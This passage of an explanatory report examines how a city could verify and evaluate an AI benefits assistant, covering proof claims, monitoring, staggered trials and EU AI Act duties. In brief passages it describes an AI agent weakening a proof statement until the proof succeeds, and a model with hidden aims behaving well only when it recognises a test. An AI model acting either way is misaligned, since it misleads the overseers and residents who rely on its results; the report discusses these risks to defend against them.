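In a detailed 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson compares the proposal with what engineers can do now. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, its developers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only around a fifth of the risk to software, so a perfect proof of the code would not have removed most of the risk. As for modelling a human body, the leading cell simulation of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Dickson also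 asks how a buyer would know that her machine matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden changes.

The defenders reply that critics often imagine a more ambitious plan than the real one. Omohundro explains that the DNA machine would only check each request against a list of permitted sequences drawn up by a biosafety board. The proof shows that nobody can get around the list, but it doesn't cover the experts' judgement about what to include. Defenders also point out that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that they write theirs down so other people can examine them.

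Hatfield-Dodds has replied that monitoring is an excellent idea, but that nobody would need it if they really had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" but a weaker one to the design, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions is more useful when monitoring can detect that those assumptions have failed.

### How much of this debate applies to social effects

The critics are right about predicting people, and the defenders largely agree with them. The defenders recommend the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains. They do not think it suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what individuals do, except where individual differences average out in a large population.

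That exception doesn't cover a city with 100,000 applications a year, because residents don't act independently. Suppose the city asks 10,000 eligible residents for a new payslip, and each has a 75% chance of replying. If they acted independently, the number of replies would fall between 7,400 and 7,600 about 98% of the time. But a confusing letter confuses thousands of them at once, and a news story about false debts could frighten thousands more. Either could push the number of replies outside that range, because averaging over many people evens out their individual differences but not the effect of a cause they share.

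The critics' demand for near-certainty applies less well to a benefits office. Dickson argues that a 1% chance of producing a dangerous virus is far too high for a guarantee to be interesting, because one failure could be a catastrophe and an attacker would look for it. But a proved limit of 1% on wrong refusals of benefits would be very useful, because the city could correct many of the remaining errors on appeal. The city would still have to make sure that the errors didn't all fall on the same kind of family, as Robodebt's false debts fell on people with irregular work.

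The defenders' idea of covering a range of possibilities is also useful, though it can't replace evidence. Suppose the city stops a resident's benefit if she doesn't send the payslip. If it assumes that between 60% and 90% of the 10,000 eligible residents will reply, it can prove that between 1,000 and 4,000 of them will lose their benefits. The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumed range, which has to come from experience with real letters. If the city allows for any reply rate from zero to 100%, the bound is certain to be true, but it runs from no residents losing their benefits to all 10,000 losing them.

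The city can get a much better guarantee by changing the rule so that payments continue until a caseworker has spoken to the resident. Then nobody loses a benefit just for not replying, whatever the reply rate. A verifier can prove that the payment service follows this rule without modeling how people behave. However, the city will pay some people who no longer qualify. If 2,000 of them each receive one extra monthly payment of $300, the rule costs $600,000, and the council has to decide whether the protection is worth that.

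## Stating the guarantee, and gathering the evidence that proof cannot give

Once a supplier has proved something about the benefits assistant, somebody has to describe the result to people who will never read the proof. Suppose the supplier has proved that the rules module applies the council's income limits correctly, and its brochure announces that "the assistant is verified safe and fair". A careful record of the same proof might look like this:

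| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and version | The income test in the rules module, version 4.2, installed on 1 March |
| Property in plain words | A resident passes the test exactly when her recorded income is at or below the limit for her household. Incomplete or impossible records go to a caseworker. |
| Property in logic | For every record r: if valid(r), then pass(r) ⇔ income(r) ≤ limit(r); if not, refer(r) |
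| Assumptions | The formal rule matches the council's articles, with Article 12 taking priority over Article 30. The installed program does what its source code says. |
| Tools trusted | The SMT solver, and the program that translates the module's code into constraints |
| Not proved | That the recorded facts are true; the other eligibility tests and the amount paid; anything about the language model or the risk model; that eligible families receive the money |
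| What voids the claim | Any change to the test's code, the articles behind it or their official interpretation |

A valid record gives the income as a whole number of dollars, zero or more, and states whether the household has a disabled member and whether the resident shares a home with people outside the household. The council's three articles then set the limit at $2,600, $1,700 or $2,000. The words "exactly when" rule out a module that refuses everyone.

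The brochure says "the assistant" instead of "the income test", and uses two adjectives instead of stating the property that was proved. A resident could reasonably believe that the language model's advice is reliable and that the risk model treats groups equally, though the proof covers neither. The city could instead tell her, "We have proved that the income test follows the council's limits, but not that the assistant recorded your income correctly, so please check that figure."

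### Signs of a misleading claim

Suppliers often leave out the details a buyer would need. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets, forms with 23 questions that American governments ask AI suppliers to answer. Twenty-one contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer can't interpret without knowing what was in the test. Several suppliers told the researchers that they saw the form as a chance to advertise. Others may have had better reasons for saying little, since the forms are voluntary and competitors can often read them. A buyer who receives a vague answer should therefore ask further questions before rejecting the supplier.

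Vagueness is harder to spot in a formal proof because the statement looks exact. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI tool had to formalise a deliberately wrong step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement became true because no case could contradict it. A supplier could make the same mistake with an assumption that no real application meets. A buyer can check for this by asking for one ordinary application that satisfies every assumption.

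The proof may also be about a description that doesn't match the program. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude returned what was essentially a published textbook version, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code. Testing the program against the description, as AWS does with Cedar, is a partial remedy that takes little work.

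A buyer, auditor or journalist should be suspicious when:

- The claim is about a whole product, but the proof covers one component.
- "Safe", "fair" or "accurate" appears without a formula or a described test.
- There is no version number, so nobody can tell whether the proof applies to the system in service.
- The supplier can't produce a realistic case that meets the assumptions.
- An AI model wrote the description of the code, the specification and the proof, and no person reviewed the first two.
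- The supplier counts the properties it proved but leaves out those on which the verifier timed out.
- Nobody will say what remains unproved.

A journalist who can ask only one question should probably ask about the last of these, because a supplier that understands its own proof can answer immediately.

### Evidence for what the proof leaves out

The "not proved" and "assumptions" rows tell the city what other evidence to collect. Different premises need different methods:

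| Premise | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The environment model is still true | Continuous monitoring | Covers only what the system records |
| The language model extracts facts correctly | Random samples checked by people | The checkers make mistakes too |
| Few eligible people are refused | Appeal results, plus a sample of refusals without appeals | Many people never appeal |
| More eligible families receive benefits | A randomised or staggered rollout | Takes months and needs a count of people who never applied |

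Some assumptions are easy to monitor. The rules module can count the invalid records it refers to caseworkers. If the number jumps from 50 a week to 500, the language model may have started to handle missing incomes differently. The proof still holds, but caseworkers have ten times as many records to sort out. The city can also measure how long a caseworker has a file open before approving a refusal. Approvals after ten seconds would be good evidence that caseworkers aren't reading the files, though longer times wouldn't prove that they are.

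To check fact extraction, two caseworkers could read the same 1,000 randomly chosen applications without seeing what the model recorded, and settle their differences before comparing their answers with the model's. If the model recorded at least one fact wrongly in 30 of the 1,000 applications, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4.3%. At 100,000 applications a year, that would mean roughly 2,000 to 4,300 faulty records.

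The city needs to sample the model's replies separately. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* contains 459 questions about SNAP, the American food-assistance programme that California runs as CalFresh. Claude Opus 5, the leading model on its leaderboard, answered 76.93% correctly. Vals AI divides the questions into seven stages, starting before a person applies. The city could also sample replies by stage, because advice that is good on average could still be poor for residents whose working hours have just been cut.

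Appeals reveal wrong refusals, but only among people who appeal. Suppose the city refuses 20,000 applications a year, 1,000 residents appeal, and 400 win. That 40% success rate can't be applied to all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 400 also exclude wrong refusals that nobody appealed, which caseworkers can estimate by re-examining a random sample of the other 19,000. If they find 25 wrong in a sample of 500, about 950 of the 19,000 are probably wrong, give or take a few hundred. Appeals would then have caught only about 30% of the wrong refusals. Some appeals also succeed because of new evidence, so the city should record why each one succeeded.

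### Measuring whether more families receive benefits

The assistant is supposed to improve take-up, the share of eligible families who receive a benefit. In *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026) report that eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year. They argue that a system that catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off eligible people has failed.

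Their positive example is Wisconsin, which used AI to speed up occupational licensing. The state issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period. This is encouraging, but a comparison over time can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in those years, such as in the number of people applying.

A staggered rollout avoids that problem. The city could divide itself into 40 districts, give the assistant to 20 chosen at random in January, and give it to the rest in July. Before July, any difference in take-up beyond chance is due to the assistant. If take-up averages 62% in the first group and 58% in the second, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of districts and how much they vary. If take-up typically varies by about 5 points between districts, the 95% range is about 1 to 7 points, however many thousands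 of people live in each. The city also needs to estimate, perhaps with a survey, how many eligible families never applied.

Evaluations of real tools differ in how close they come to measuring a social outcome. When a chatbot advises caseworkers, the caseworker's answer matters more than the chatbot's because it is the one the client hears. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies how a chatbot's accuracy affects the accuracy of the caseworkers who use it.

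Nava, a company that built a chatbot for benefits caseworkers, describes a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers. The trial measured how accurately they answered hypothetical client questions, based on real experiences, when they saw the chatbot's responses. A 14-week pilot in Los Angeles then studied the tool's use in daily work. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases, but that use tended to decline over time. The trial is good evidence that the chatbot can help caseworkers answer questions. It doesn't show that more clients received benefits, and the decline in use is a reason not to assume that they did.

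In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised access to an algorithm that helped child protection workers decide which reports to investigate, with a sample of 4,681. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to complementary information. A proof about the algorithm alone could not have shown any of these effects. The trial tested the algorithm together with the people who used it, so an agency with different staff or procedures might get a different result.

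### Which updates need a new proof

A proof covers one system S, one property Φ and one set of assumptions E. If S or Φ changes, the supplier has to prove the claim again. If anything else changes, the city should check whether E still holds, and needs a new proof only if it doesn't.

| Change | Proof | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New language model or prompt | The proofs about the income test and the payment gate still hold | Take new samples of extracted facts and replies |
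| Edited code in the income test | Repeat | Run the whole assistant on some known cases |
| New exception in the law, or a court ruling | Revise the specification, then repeat | Ask caseworkers to try difficult cases |
| Retrained risk model | Repeat every proof that depends on its weights | Measure the rates for each group again |
| Different people apply | Repeat group-fairness proofs if the population model no longer fits | Measure the rates for each group again |
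| New compiler or processor | Check that the assumptions cover it | Compare outputs on the old and new machines |
| Fewer caseworkers | No change | Check reading times and appeal results |

Loss of staff is the easiest of these changes to miss. It raises the number of refusals per caseworker, but the software hasn't changed, so no verifier will flag it.

An AI tool may repair a broken proof after an edit, which saves a lot of work. A person should still compare the new statement with the old one because, as Tolmach and Klaus point out, an AI agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement until the proof succeeds.

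Engineers in fields such as nuclear power keep a broader record called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that engineers should maintain the safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. They warn against "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision somebody has already made. The city can reduce that risk by giving each verification claim an expiry date and naming an official who must withdraw the claim if one of its conditions fails.

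### What the rules require

Official rules require much of this evidence but mostly let organisations choose their own measures and pass marks. Yorke analysed 37 documents on AI in public services, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU institutions. Both sets call for testing before use, monitoring afterwards, new tests after changes, and human review where the stakes are high.

The UK government's testing framework, for example, gives an illustrative threshold that requires reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A benefits assistant could meet that threshold with unacceptable outputs in almost 20,000 of its 100,000 applications. A guide by public audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, but sets no limit on how often the answers may differ. Yorke analysed what the documents ask for and did not measure whether public bodies comply.

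The EU's AI Act is stricter for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include certain systems that control access to essential public services. If the city were in the EU, its assistant would probably qualify. Yorke lists the main duties:

- The provider, which develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, must test it against measures and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. It must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions.
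- The deployer, which uses the system, must give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must suspend use under specified risk conditions.
- Certain public bodies must also register their use and assess its effect on fundamental rights.

A city that builds its own assistant on a purchased language model may be both provider and deployer. For many high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance. The Act requires "probabilistic thresholds", which suit statistical tests better than proofs. A proof about the rules module could therefore support the city's documentation, but it wouldn't replace the tests.

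These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

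Systems already in service before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that installs its assistant in 2027 could therefore have almost three more years to comply, unless the assistant's design changes significantly before then.

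One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Providers that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. Until more are published, providers have less guidance on how much evidence is enough.

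Yorke proposes that organisations write a short assurance record stating the intended use, the version tested, the cases left out of the test, the results, the rule for human review and the person responsible. It would also list the properties that were not tested. The verification claim for the income test could be one entry in the record. She has not tested whether such a record improves scrutiny.

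### Whether anyone has to understand the model first

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts' ability to explain how a model works inside should not be the decisive test for using AI in decisions about benefits, though many people would make it a further condition. Such an explanation doesn't show that anyone monitors the model's use or that residents can appeal. Societies don't demand such explanations of human experts either. A hospital lets a surgeon operate because of her training, examinations and results, and can withdraw permission, though nobody can trace the mental process behind each decision.

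They also argue that permission should apply to a specific use, because a model's abilities vary so much between similar tasks. In one experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer.

Konrad and colleagues would instead require six things of each use: a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible party, a way for people to contest decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented and 0 if it isn't, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

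VC = min(v₁, …, v₆).

If the city lacks only an agreed procedure for switching the assistant off, its score is zero and it may not use the assistant, however accurate the model is. A supplier therefore cannot make up for a missing appeal process with good test results. A city can still score 1 with weak practice, such as an appeal process that takes a year, so it is important to measure response times as well, as Konrad and colleagues ask.

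The strongest reply is that a model with hidden aims might behave well only when it recognises a test, whereas a surgeon's record is informative because she operates on real patients. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, tried to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. Given one of each, it would correctly identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If a model acted on that ability, good test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in service, and inspecting its internals might be the most direct way to learn this.

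Konrad and colleagues accept this, and consider such inspection necessary where no other evidence is reliable, but not sufficient. In one medical study, understanding what a model represented did not ensure that it gave the right answer. Researchers could detect information about a hazard inside the model 53 percentage points more often than the model's answers reflected it.

The reply does show that tests alone are too weak for a model that might recognise them, but current explanations of large models are also too incomplete to settle the question. The city has two other protections. The proof about the payment gate covers every text the model could send, even if the model behaves well only during tests. For advice, which the gate doesn't cover, the city can check a random sample of ordinary conversations afterwards, so nothing in them can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

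Another argument for transparency is that people can't contest a decision they don't understand. The European Commission says applicants for public benefits may find it hard to establish whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged them. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) compares 30 disputes over government benefits by how much access the challengers had to the system. In Idaho, people who challenged a Medicaid system obtained full access and won a remedy, while a challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system failed without any. But California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits even though challengers had no access. Access plausibly helps, but the cases differ in too many other ways to prove that it decides the outcome.

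This argument supports a right to the recorded facts, the rule applied and the reason for the decision, which the city can provide without explaining the language model's weights. That right is harder to meet with the risk model. If nobody can tell a family chosen for review which facts raised their score, the city would do better to use a simpler model that caseworkers can understand, provided it finds errors about as well.
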